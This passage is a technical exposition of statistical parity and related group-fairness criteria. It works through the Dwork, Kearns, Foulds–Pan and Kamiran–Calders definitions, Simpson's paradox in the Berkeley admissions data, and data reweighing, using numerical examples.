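Dividing the last line by P(Ŷ = y) instead gives P(A = a | Ŷ = y) = P(A = a) for any prediction that someone receives. The people who receive each prediction therefore have the same demographics as the population. When the tolerance is zero, this condition is equivalent to every group receiving each prediction at the same rate.

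Checking exact parity also requires fewer comparisons than the proof suggests, because if every group has the same rates as one reference group, all the groups match each other. This shortcut fails with a positive tolerance. Suppose the reference group has a selection rate of 35%, two other groups have rates of 40% and 30%, and the tolerance is 0.05. Both are within the tolerance of the reference group, but they are 10 percentage points apart. If an auditor compares two groups only with a third, the gap between them can be as large as 2ε.

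### Where zero correlation is enough

For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, independence takes only one number to check. Code group 1 as 1 and group 2 as 0, and selection as 1 and rejection as 0. The covariance of the two variables, which is the numerator of their correlation, is

P(selected, group 1) − P(selected) × P(group 1) = π(1 − π)(p₁ − p₂)

where π is group 1's share of the applicants. In the running example this is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.036, or 36 people in 1,000, the number of places the employer would have to move to reach parity. If both groups have members, π(1 − π) is positive, so the correlation is zero only when the selection rates are equal.

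When the output is a score, zero correlation with group membership guarantees only that the groups have equal average scores. A single cut-off can still select them at different rates, as in the earlier example of two groups with unequal spreads.

Baer and colleagues call independence a strong criterion because no aspect of the predictions' distribution may depend on the protected attribute. They mention a weaker form that requires only equal averages and possibly equal variances. Even matching both does not guarantee independence. Suppose half of one group scores 4 and half scores 6, while in the other group an eighth score 3, three quarters score 5 and an eighth score 7. Both groups have an average of 5 and a variance of 1, but they have no score in common, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and anyone who sees a score can tell the person's group. A lender with a cut-off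 of 6 would approve half of the first group and an eighth of the second.

### What a positive tolerance permits

Exact parity is rarely achievable, if only because groups contain whole numbers of people. Definition 3.1 leaves ε open, so someone has to decide how much inequality to accept. The running example satisfies statistical parity at a tolerance of 0.15 but fails it at any lower tolerance.

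When the total number of places is fixed, a tolerance can be expressed as a number of places. For this employer, each percentage point of the gap corresponds to 2.4 places (1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.01). A tolerance of 0.05 would let it give 216 places to group 1 and 124 to group 2, for rates of 36% and 31%. That is 12 places away from exact parity, so the employer would have to move 24 places instead of 36.

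Sampling error makes it harder to show that an employer's selection rates differ by more than a tolerance than to show that they differ at all. Kamiran and Calders note that the usual test can compare the gap with any chosen value d₀, including zero, by subtracting d₀ from the gap before dividing by the standard error. The employer's gap of 15 points is almost five standard errors above zero, well past the conventional threshold of 1.96. It is only 1.7 standard errors above a tolerance of 10 points, which is too few to conclude that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

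Another way to interpret ε is to ask how well an observer who sees only a person's prediction could guess that person's group. Assume that the two groups are equally large. The best strategy is to guess, for each prediction, the group that receives it more often. The proportion of correct guesses is then

½ × Σ max(P(y), Q(y))

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference. Over all predictions, the averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to the total variation distance, so the accuracy is (1 + D_tv)/2. Under statistical parity up to ε, D_tv is at most ε, so the accuracy is at most (1 + ε)/2.

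If the groups in the running example were the same size, the observer would guess group 1 for everyone selected and group 2 for everyone rejected, and would be right 57.5% of the time. Without seeing the prediction, the observer would be right 50% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.01, seeing the prediction would raise that to at most 50.5%.

When the groups differ in size, this measure can miss a large gap altogether. Group 1 makes up 60% of the employer's actual applicants, so always guessing group 1 is right 60% of the time. Seeing the decision doesn't help the observer do better, despite a gap of 15 points, because group 1 has more members among both the selected (240 to 100) and the rejected (360 to 300). In general, the accuracy cannot exceed the larger group's share plus ε times the smaller group's share, which is 66% here, and it can be well below that limit.

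A small tolerance also limits how much later decision makers' approval rates can differ between the two groups, provided that they know only whether each applicant was selected. Suppose a bank decides on loans using only whether this employer selected someone. The bank treats all selected people alike and all rejected people alike, so its approval rates for the two groups cannot differ by more than the employer's 15 points. This guarantee no longer holds if the bank also considers a home address or a surname.

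### What a prediction reveals about membership

Proposition 3.1 in Dwork and colleagues' paper lists two consequences of statistical parity up to ε, for every set of predictions O. The first is that the probability of receiving a prediction in O differs between S and T by at most ε. This follows from the definition, since total variation distance is the largest such difference.

The second consequence goes in the opposite direction, from prediction to group. According to the proposition, if a person's prediction is in O, their probabilities of belonging to S and to T differ by at most ε.

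The second statement is false for small selection rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and an employer selects 20 people from S and 10 from T. The selection rates are 2% and 1%, so ε is 0.01. But two thirds of the people selected come from S and one third from T, a difference of 33 percentage points, while the proposition allows at most 1.

When the groups differ in size, the second statement is false even at zero tolerance. Under exact parity in the running example, 60% of the people selected belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, a difference of 20 points, while ε is 0. The paper's explanation in words, that a prediction provides no information about membership, is right at zero tolerance, because the shares among the people selected are the same as among all applicants. But the formula compares the two shares with each other instead of with the shares among all applicants, so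 it also requires groups of equal size. Dwork and colleagues' theorems about when similar treatment of similar people leads to parity do not use the second statement, so the mistake does not affect them.

For equal groups, a corrected version holds on average. The following table gives the figures for the employer that selects 2% and 1%.

| Prediction | Share of all applicants | From S | From T | Difference (points) |
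|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1.5% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 |
| Rejected | 98.5% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0.5 |

Weighting each difference by the share of applicants who receive the prediction gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 percentage point, which equals ε. When two groups of equal size receive a prediction at rates p and q, the share of all applicants who receive it is (p + q)/2, and the groups' shares of those recipients differ by |p − q|/(p + q). The product is |p − q|/2, and its sum over all predictions is always the total variation distance.

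For a prediction, or set of predictions, given to a share s of all applicants, the difference in membership can be as large as ε/(2s). In the example this is 0.01/0.03, or one third. Rarer predictions can therefore reveal more about group membership. Suppose an employer wants neither of two equal-sized groups to make up more than 55% of the people it selects. If it selects 1.5% of applicants, the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, compared with 10 points if it selects half.

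A tolerance on ratios limits what any prediction, even a rare one, reveals about a person's group. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds and Pan, 2018) requires that, for every prediction, the ratio of the rates at which any two groups receive it lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Foulds and Pan call this differential fairness, after differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics that reveal little about any one person. Dwork and colleagues had used the same kind of ratio as one way to compare the treatment of two individuals.

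By Bayes' rule, once an observer learns the prediction, the odds that someone belongs to S rather than T are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' rates for that prediction. If no ratio exceeds e^ε, no prediction can multiply or divide the odds by more than e^ε. With selection rates of 2% for S and 1% for T, learning that someone got a place changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, so differential fairness requires an ε of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A small gap between low rates therefore no longer counts as near-equality, and the bound holds for groups of any size.

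### Differences and ratios

Total variation distance gives an additive tolerance, a fixed limit on the gap between selection rates in percentage points. The four-fifths rule uses a ratio and allows a gap of up to one fifth of the higher rate, so the permitted gap shrinks as selection rates fall.

| Higher selection rate | Lowest rate allowed by a ratio of 0.8 | Lowest rate allowed by ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
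| 90% | 72% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 35% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 0% |

An additive tolerance of 0.05 is stricter than the four-fifths rule when the higher selection rate is above 25% and looser when it is below. When the higher rate is 5% or less, the tolerance permits any lower rate for the other group. For example, an employer that hires 2% of one group and nobody from the other satisfies statistical parity up to 0.05.

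Hiring in several stages has the same effect. Suppose each of three stages passes 50% of the remaining members of one group and 45% of the other. The gap is 5 percentage points after the first stage. After the third, 12.5% and 9.1% of the original applicants remain, so the gap has narrowed to 3.4 points. Over the three stages, the ratio of the groups' cumulative pass rates falls from 0.90 to 0.81 to 0.73. The process therefore stays within an additive tolerance of 0.05 throughout but fails a four-fifths test after the third stage.

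Ratios also have a defect: they depend on which prediction is counted. In the running example, the ratio is 0.625 for selections but exactly 0.80 for rejections (60% against 75%). An employer well below the four-fifths threshold for selections would therefore meet it if the agencies counted rejections. The difference is 15 percentage points either way. US guidelines specify selection rates for hiring, but the choice is less obvious for a program that labels defendants as high or low risk.

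Differential fairness avoids the choice by applying the limit to every prediction. Foulds and Pan describe a fictional university that admits 93% of women and 87% of men of one race, and 73% of women and 69% of men of another. The admission rates differ by a factor of at most 1.35. The rejection rates range from 7% to 31%, a factor of more than 4, and this larger ratio sets ε at about 1.5. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.8 for both selections and rejections is much stricter than the usual rule. With two groups, it allows a gap of at most 11 points, at rates of 56% and 44%.

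A limit on every ratio also limits the difference. Dwork and colleagues show that if no ratio exceeds e^ε, the total variation distance is at most 1 − e^(−ε). A limit on the difference does not limit the ratio, since rates of 1% and 0% differ by one percentage point but have no finite ratio. Differential fairness is therefore unreliable in small samples. If none of a group's five applicants is hired, the calculated ε is infinite, whatever the employer's policy.

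Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless the application provides a reason to prefer differences. This seems right for competitive jobs and other scarce goods, because an additive tolerance can approve a rule that excludes a group completely. But the number of people affected is often a good reason to look at the difference. If this employer selected group 2 at group 1's rate, it would select 60 more of group 2's 400 applicants, which is the 15-point gap multiplied by 400. In a benefit programme with a million applicants from the worse-off group, a one-point gap means 10,000 people, even if the ratio is 0.99. Publishing the selection rates with the numbers of applicants lets readers calculate both measures.

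### The choice of comparison group

A definition with a tolerance also has to specify which groups' rates to compare. Dwork and colleagues suggest taking the comparison group T to be everyone outside S, and describe this as comparing S with the general population. These are different comparisons, because the general population includes S.

Let S make up a share π of the population. The population's selection rate is a weighted average of the rate in S and the rate among everyone else:

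p_all = π × p_S + (1 − π) × p_rest

Subtracting this from p_S gives

p_S − p_all = (1 − π) × (p_S − p_rest)

The gap between S and the whole population is therefore 1 − π times the gap between S and everyone else. In the running example, the selection rate is 25% for group 2 and 34% for the whole applicant pool, so the gap is 9 points instead of 15. For group 1, the gap with the pool is 6 points. With a tolerance of 0.10, the employer fails if the auditor compares the two groups but passes if the auditor compares either group with the pool. The same factor applies to total variation distance with any number of predictions.

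A group's gap is smaller when it is compared with the whole population than when it is compared with everyone else, and this effect is strongest for large groups. Suppose a group makes up 90% of the population and has a selection rate of 20%, while everyone else has a rate of 70%. The overall rate is 25%, so the group is 5 points behind the population but 50 points behind everyone else. At zero tolerance, the choice of comparison makes no difference, because a group with exactly the same rate as the population must also have the same rate as everyone else.

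When there are more than two groups, comparing one group with everyone else can hide a gap. Kamiran and Calders handle several groups by merging all but one into a single category. Suppose three equally large groups have selection rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. Merging the first and third gives a rate of 40%, which matches the second group's rate exactly. The second group's score is therefore zero, although its rate is 10 points below the first group's. Comparing every pair would reveal this gap and the 20-point gap between the first and third groups. The four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, so it would flag the third group, whose ratio is 0.6, but not the second, whose ratio of 0.8 just meets the threshold.

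The widest gap between groups' observed rates tends to grow with the number of groups, because the highest and lowest rates are partly a matter of luck. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection and each group has 100 applicants. With two groups, the gap between the observed rates averages about 6 points. With ten groups, the gap between the highest and lowest averages about 15. The employer would usually meet a fixed tolerance of 0.10 with two groups and usually exceed it with ten, although its policy is the same.

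The number of groups grows quickly when auditors combine attributes such as race, sex and disability. Foulds and Pan argue for combining them because Black women, for example, may be treated in ways that don't show up in the figures for women or for Black people. They prove that a rule that satisfies differential fairness with tolerance ε for all combinations also satisfies it with tolerance 2ε for each attribute alone. In fact, it does so with tolerance ε, because the rate for women overall is a weighted average of the rates for women of each race, and an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. The same argument applies to differences in selection rates. But equal rates for men and women overall, and for each race overall, can coexist with large gaps between the combinations.

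## 2011 to 2021: equal group rates with unequal treatment inside the groups

Statistical parity limits the gap between groups' selection rates but does not restrict which members of a group a decision maker selects. In the 2011 paper that defined parity with a tolerance, Dwork and colleagues argued that this makes parity inadequate as a general definition of fairness. They gave three examples of rules that satisfy parity but treat individuals unfairly.

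A decision maker can hire two groups at the same rate and still, out of ignorance, pick the wrong people from one of them. Suppose the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An organisation that looks for talented people by selecting for an economics background will get strong candidates from the majority and weak ones from the minority. If it knew about this difference and took group membership into account, it could recruit engineers from the minority instead.

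An employer can also deliberately hire unqualified members of a group so that their poor performance will seem to justify excluding the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the running example, exact parity gives 204 places to group 1 and 136 to group 2. If the employer fills the 204 places with qualified people, it can still fill the other 136 in very different ways.

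| How the employer chooses from group 2 | Qualified people among the 136 | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants first | 120 | 88% |
| At random | about 41 | 30% |
| Unqualified applicants only | 0 | 0% |

Both groups have a selection rate of 34% in every row. Choosing at random from group 2 requires only a lack of interest in the group, not malice, but it still gives the group a bad record. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version in job interviews, where some firms under audit make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones. In the worst case, true positive rates of 68% for group 1 and 0% for group 2 would show the unequal treatment, but an auditor can calculate them only by finding out which rejected applicants were qualified.

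In the remaining example, a company shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but chooses members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of the other who are not. If 100 people in each group see it, and 40 from the first group and 2 from the second click on it, 95% of those who click belong to the first group. The company can therefore still learn who belongs to which group, even though both groups see the advertisement at the same rate.

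The same weakness lets a company single out part of a protected group. Suppose a fifth of HIV-positive people have AIDS. An advertiser could put everyone with AIDS and a fifth of HIV-negative people into one market segment, which satisfies parity between the two groups, and then refuse to deal with anyone in that segment. It would lose a fifth of its HIV-negative business. Dwork and colleagues say the tactic would lose only a little of that business, but this is true only if the people it targets are a small part of the protected group.

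### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different requirement, that a rule should treat similar individuals similarly. It depends on a metric, a function d(x, y) that states how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The rule M gives each person a probability of receiving each prediction. For every pair of people, it must satisfy

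D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a distance between probability distributions, such as total variation distance. Mathematicians call this kind of limit on how fast an output can change a Lipschitz condition.

Suppose the metric is the difference between two applicants' test scores, divided by 100. Applicants who score 60 and 65 are 0.05 apart, so their chances of selection may differ by at most 5 percentage points. A cut-off at 62 violates the condition because it makes their chances 0% and 100%. A lottery satisfies it if each extra point on the test adds one percentage point to the chance of selection. The condition therefore usually requires some randomness near the borderline, which many employers and applicants would find strange.

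A rule that gives everyone the same lottery always satisfies the condition, since it never treats two people differently. Among the rules that satisfy it, the decision maker can choose the one with the lowest expected loss by its own measure. Dwork and colleagues show that finding this rule is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. They had online advertising in mind. A tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and Capital One used the segments to decide which credit cards to show. In their scheme, the metric would be public and might come from a regulator or civil rights organisation.

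The condition rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy if the metric places qualified people from both groups close together. An employer that selects 68% of the qualified people in group 1 must then select about 68% of those in group 2. But the condition only limits how differently a rule may treat people, so it does not require the employer to prefer a qualified applicant to an unqualified one.

### When similar treatment leads to parity

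Whether the Lipschitz condition also produces statistical parity depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, which measures how different they are according to the metric. If each group is imagined as a pile of earth spread over the different kinds of applicant, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

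Dwork and colleagues prove that when the condition uses total variation distance, the gap between two groups' selection rates is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. If each member of one group is matched with a member of the other, each person's chance of selection differs from their match's by at most the distance between them, so the groups' selection rates differ by at most the average distance between matches. The matching with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that average is the earthmover distance. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that satisfies the condition produces a gap of exactly this size.

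One possible metric for the running example considers only qualifications. It assigns a distance of 0 to two equally qualified people and 1 to a qualified and an unqualified person. Half of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are qualified. Making the two distributions match means moving 20% of one group's distribution a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.20. The gap in selection rates can reach 20 points, and does so if the employer selects every qualified applicant and nobody else. With only 340 places, a lottery among the 420 qualified applicants would give about 243 to group 1 and 97 to group 2, as Thorndike's criterion requires.

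If the metric puts qualified and unqualified people only 0.25 apart, the earthmover distance and the largest possible gap both fall to 0.05. But the employer can no longer give a qualified applicant more than a 25-point advantage. With 340 places, the best it can do is select 48.5% of qualified applicants and 23.5% of unqualified ones, so only 204 of those selected are qualified. A metric like this brings the groups close together by treating qualifications as less important.

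### Imposing parity when the groups differ

The Lipschitz condition and parity can conflict if the groups are far apart. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender with two loan advertisements, one with better terms, and a protected group that makes up a tenth of the population. In a population of 1,000, people fall into two clusters under the metric. The cluster with low credit scores contains 90 members of the protected group and 90 others, and the cluster with high scores contains 10 members and 810 others. People in the same cluster are almost identical under the metric, so they must have almost the same chance of seeing the better advertisement. Since 90% of the protected group is in the low cluster and 90% of everyone else is in the high one, the groups' overall chances can be equal only if both clusters have the same chance, which means the lender would have to ignore credit scores.

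Giving up parity can also harm the protected group. A lender that dislikes the group could show the low cluster a hostile message instead of the less attractive loan. This would drive away 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else, and the Lipschitz condition would permit it.

Dwork and colleagues' solution requires parity and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes it between members of different groups. The procedure first matches each member of the protected group with one or more members of the other group, possibly at random, so that the matches are spread evenly over the other group and the total distance between matched members is as small as possible. It then finds the best rule for the other group, taking into account the decision maker's losses on both groups. Finally, each member of the protected group gets the same treatment as their match.

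In the running example, with the metric that considers only qualifications, the procedure matches all 120 qualified members of group 2 with qualified members of group 1. Each of the 280 unqualified members has a 2 in 7 chance of a qualified match, which is just enough to spread the matches evenly across group 1. The results below assume that the employer selects 68% of the qualified people in group 1 and nobody else.

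| | Chance of selection, group 1 | Chance of selection, group 2 | Selected from group 1 | Selected from group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 68% | 68% | 204 | 82 |
| Unqualified | 0% | 19% | 0 | 54 |
| All | 34% | 34% | 204 | 136 |

Qualified people have the same chance of being selected in both groups, which prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy. The drawback is that unqualified people have a 19% chance in group 2 and none in group 1, so the employer selects 54 people who cannot do the job. It could select 120 qualified people from group 2 instead of 82, but only by giving them a better chance than equally qualified people in group 1.

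One argument for the scheme is that comparisons between groups are often less reliable than comparisons within them. Another is that people with unequal access to resources may have potential that the metric does not reflect. For the second case, Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. Race-norming, which Congress banned in 1991, was an adjustment of this kind, because it treated applicants at the same percentile within their own groups as equals.

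### The difficulty of obtaining a metric

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the availability of a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs to compare, and in the running example 240,000 of them pair one person from each group. They suggest that machine learning could supply distances within a group and human experts could judge distances between groups, but they don't specify how many pairs the experts would need to judge.

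Some institutions already use something close to a metric, such as lenders' credit scores or colleges' combinations of grades and test results. But if a test understates the ability of one group, a metric based on it will count equally able people as dissimilar, and the Lipschitz condition will then allow unequal treatment. Constructing a trustworthy metric would require settling most of what Cleary, Thorndike and their successors disagreed about. Auditors can check parity using only decisions and group membership, which is a large part of its appeal to them despite the three examples.

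### Parity by race and by sex, but not by both

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, looked for a middle way that needs no metric. They kept the comparison of rates but extended it to a much larger number of groups. Their starting point is a rule that selects Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. With 250 people in each combination, it gives these results:

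| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule satisfies statistical parity exactly by race and by sex, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally, and they found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common methods for making predictors fair often satisfied constraints on single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations of those attributes.

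Nobody can require parity for every possible subgroup, because the people whom a rule rejects are themselves a subgroup, with a selection rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a collection of groups in advance, such as all combinations of race, sex and disability. A rule satisfies their version of statistical parity with tolerance γ if, for every group g in the collection,

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

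P(g) is the group's share of the population, and the second factor is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. In the running example, the product is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 for group 2 and the same for group 1. The product for each of the four combinations of race and sex in the table is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Checking the definition is easy for a short list of groups, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, and 59,048 groups if the list also includes broader ones such as women or disabled women. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching such a collection for a violation is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning, in which a program looks for a rule that predicts better than chance, without assuming that a perfect rule exists. Suppose an employer selects half of all applicants. If a group has an unusually high selection rate, guessing "selected"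 for its members and "rejected" for everyone else is right more than half the time. Conversely, if membership of some group predicts the decisions better than chance, either that group or everyone outside it has an unusual selection rate.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm solves this problem quickly in every case, even for simple collections of subgroups, such as those defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But ordinary methods such as logistic regression often solve the learning problem well on real data, and because of the equivalence, an auditor can use them to look for unfair treatment of subgroups.

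To train a fair predictor, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs. The Learner proposes a predictor, the Auditor finds the subgroup with the worst violation, and the Learner adjusts to reduce both its errors and the violation. The result is a random mixture of predictors. One version of the algorithm provably gets close to the most accurate fair mixture in a polynomial number of rounds, if each program can solve its own learning problem. They tested a simpler version, whose guarantee holds only in the limit, on crime data with 18 protected attributes. It roughly equalized false positive rates across many subgroups while still making useful predictions. They did not test selection rates, although the same method applies to them.

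### The treatment of small groups

Because the definition multiplies each gap by the group's size, it allows very large gaps for small groups. Suppose Black women are 2% of an employer's applicants, and it selects 34% of all applicants but no Black women. The weighted gap is 0.02 × 0.34 = 0.0068, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Foulds and Pan object that the weighting gives the least protection to the minorities who often need it most. In their example, a rule selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's weighted gap is 0.175 if it makes up half the population, but only 0.007 if it makes up 1%.

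Weighting also makes it possible to hide a violation by dividing a group. If group 2 in the running example is split into four equal subgroups, each with a selection rate of 25%, each subgroup has a weighted gap of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. All four satisfy a tolerance of 0.01, although group 2 as a whole has a weighted gap of 0.036. An auditor who uses this definition has to check the broad groups as well as the narrow ones.

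Differential fairness, Foulds and Pan's limit on the ratio between any two groups' rates, has neither problem. The limit does not depend on group size, and applying it to the narrowest combinations also covers the broader groups. Foulds and Pan compared the two approaches by training classifiers on COMPAS data about criminal defendants.

| Training method | Accuracy | Largest ratio between subgroups' rates | Largest weighted gap |
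|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 70.0% | 2.5 | 0.062 |
| Subgroup parity | 69.0% | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| Differential fairness | 68.6% | 1.2 | 0.015 |

Training for subgroup parity greatly reduced the weighted gap but barely changed the largest ratio, as the objection implies. Training for differential fairness reduced both but lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The method was less successful on census data, where the largest ratio fell from 8.3 to 5.0, still far from equality, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

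Kearns and colleagues used the weights because nobody can estimate a small group's selection rate precisely. With 20 applicants and a true rate of 34%, the standard error is almost 11 points. This uncertainty justifies caution about declaring a violation on little data, but not tolerance of a large gap that years of records have confirmed. An auditor can address both concerns by reporting each group's unweighted rate with its margin of error.

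### Conditional statistical parity and the Berkeley admissions

Dividing people by protected attributes can reveal unfairness that the overall rates hide. Dividing them by other characteristics can suggest that an apparent unfairness has an innocent explanation. Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates only among people who share the same value of some legitimate factor L:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a, L = l) = P(Ŷ = y | L = l)

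*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who detain Black and white defendants at equal rates when they have the same number of prior convictions. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) traces this criterion to papers that Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders published in 2011 and 2013. Statisticians had used the idea much earlier, in a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley.

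In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked for the departments responsible and found that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments.

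| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| Total | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a much lower rate overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Just over half of the men but 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of applicants.

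To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' admission rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants of both sexes. The averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. The difference comes entirely from Department A, and without it both averages are 33%. Department A's 20-point gap in favour of women is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The six departments therefore did not strictly satisfy conditional statistical parity, but the violation favoured women, not men as the totals suggested.

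Another method divides the overall gap into an explained and an unexplained part. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives the formula for the explained part:

explained gap = Σ [P(l | men) − P(l | women)] × P*(l)

where P*(l) is the average of the two sexes' admission rates in department l. For Berkeley this is about 17.7 points, while the actual gap is 14.2. The choice of department therefore explains more than the whole gap, leaving 3.5 points in favour of women.

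Equal rates within every department do not guarantee equal rates overall. Foulds and Pan state a theorem that a limit on the ratios between groups' rates within each department also holds for the university as a whole, but the theorem is false when the groups apply to different departments. The employer that selects by address is a counterexample, because its rates for the two groups are equal within each district but 40% and 25% overall.

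### Who decides which factors are legitimate

The address rule satisfies conditional statistical parity if home address counts as a legitimate factor, and the formula for the explained gap attributes all 15 points to address. Any rule that uses only legitimate factors satisfies the criterion, because people with the same factors have the same chance of selection. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the criterion as closely related to fairness through blindness, which does not necessarily reduce racial disparities. They think conditional statistical parity mitigates this weakness, but that depends on which factors count as legitimate, and an employer that can choose them can justify almost any gap.

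*Bias Mitigation Methods* considers working hours a possible explanation for a pay gap between men and women, but not being a husband or a wife. Many factors are harder to classify. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) discusses a lending example in which accepting men and women with the same credit history at the same rate would disadvantage women. This can happen when past barriers have left women with weaker records than men who are just as likely to repay. Even at Berkeley, conditioning on department shows only that admissions committees did not generally favour men. It does not explain why women applied to different departments, or why those departments had so few places per applicant.

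Adding more factors also weakens the test. Ten yes-or-no factors divide 1,000 applicants into up to 1,024 categories, so most applicants would have no one to be compared with.

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that European courts should continue to decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disparity must be and what can justify it. They think this flexibility is valuable, and that software developers who fixed the factors and thresholds in code would be taking over a political decision without democratic authority. But they find the courts' use of statistics inconsistent. In some cases, judges compare the protected group's share of the people a rule disadvantages with its share of the people the rule benefits. In others, they consider only whether the protected group makes up a majority of those at a disadvantage, a test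 that Wachter et al. call negative dominance.

Negative dominance works adequately when the groups are equal in size, as in the early cases about women, but it can fail to detect discrimination against minorities. Wachter and colleagues imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that disadvantages all 10 Black employees. It can pass the test by also disadvantaging 10 white employees. In the running example, group 2 makes up 45% of the people the employer rejects and 29% of those it selects. Comparing the two shares reveals the disparity, but negative dominance does not, because 45% is less than half. A company could also pass the test by dividing women into smaller groups by race, so that no group is a majority of those disadvantaged.

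Wachter and colleagues propose that courts instead use conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence. Among people with the same relevant factors, it compares the protected group's share of those at a disadvantage with its share of those who benefit. Zero disparity is equivalent to conditional statistical parity, because independence is symmetric. For Berkeley, they calculate that women make up 42% of the admitted and 40% of the rejected after conditioning on department. The measure sets no threshold for an acceptable disparity, so judges decide that themselves.

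Standard evidence would help claimants, who often cannot afford to produce their own statistics, and would make it harder for companies to report only the most flattering measure. An average over many categories can still hide opposite biases in different departments, so judges would need the separate figures too. Developers also have to design a system before any court has ruled on it, and the proposal offers little guidance on which factors to use. To calculate the measure, companies would have to record or infer people's protected attributes, which Wachter and colleagues concede is not "a neutral request by any means".

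## 2012 to 2020: building predictors that satisfy the criterion

A programmer can try to equalize selection rates by changing the training data, the training algorithm, or the decisions made from the model's predictions. Some of these methods use a person's group only during training. Others also need it for each decision, which can be illegal in hiring even if the aim is equality.

### Weighting the training data

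Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighing, which changes how much each person in the training data counts. Everyone in group a with outcome y gets the weight

weight = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is the share expected under independence, and the denominator is the actual share. In the running example, qualified members of group 2 would make up 0.4 × 0.42 = 16.8% of applicants under independence. They actually make up 12%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.4.

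| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified | 300 | 0.84 | 252 |
| Group 1, unqualified | 300 | 1.16 | 348 |
| Group 2, qualified | 120 | 1.40 | 168 |
| Group 2, unqualified | 280 | 0.83 | 232 |

The weighted base rates are 252/600 and 168/400, both 42%. A program that trains on these data counts a mistake about a qualified member of group 2 as 1.4 mistakes. It does not need anyone's group as an input when it later makes decisions.

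For programs that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others in the same proportions. Their more intrusive method, massaging, changes the recorded outcomes. Here it would relabel 48 unqualified members of group 2 as qualified and 48 qualified members of group 1 as unqualified, choosing those a ranking program places closest to the borderline. This also brings both base rates to 42%.

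Reweighing works well against features that are useful only as proxies for group. Suppose the program's only input is whether an applicant lives in the north or south of the city, and in each district 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are qualified. Without weights, 45% of northerners and 37.5% of southerners are qualified, because more of group 1 lives in the north, so the program learns to favor northerners. With the weights, the share is 42% in both districts, so the address no longer helps predict who is qualified.

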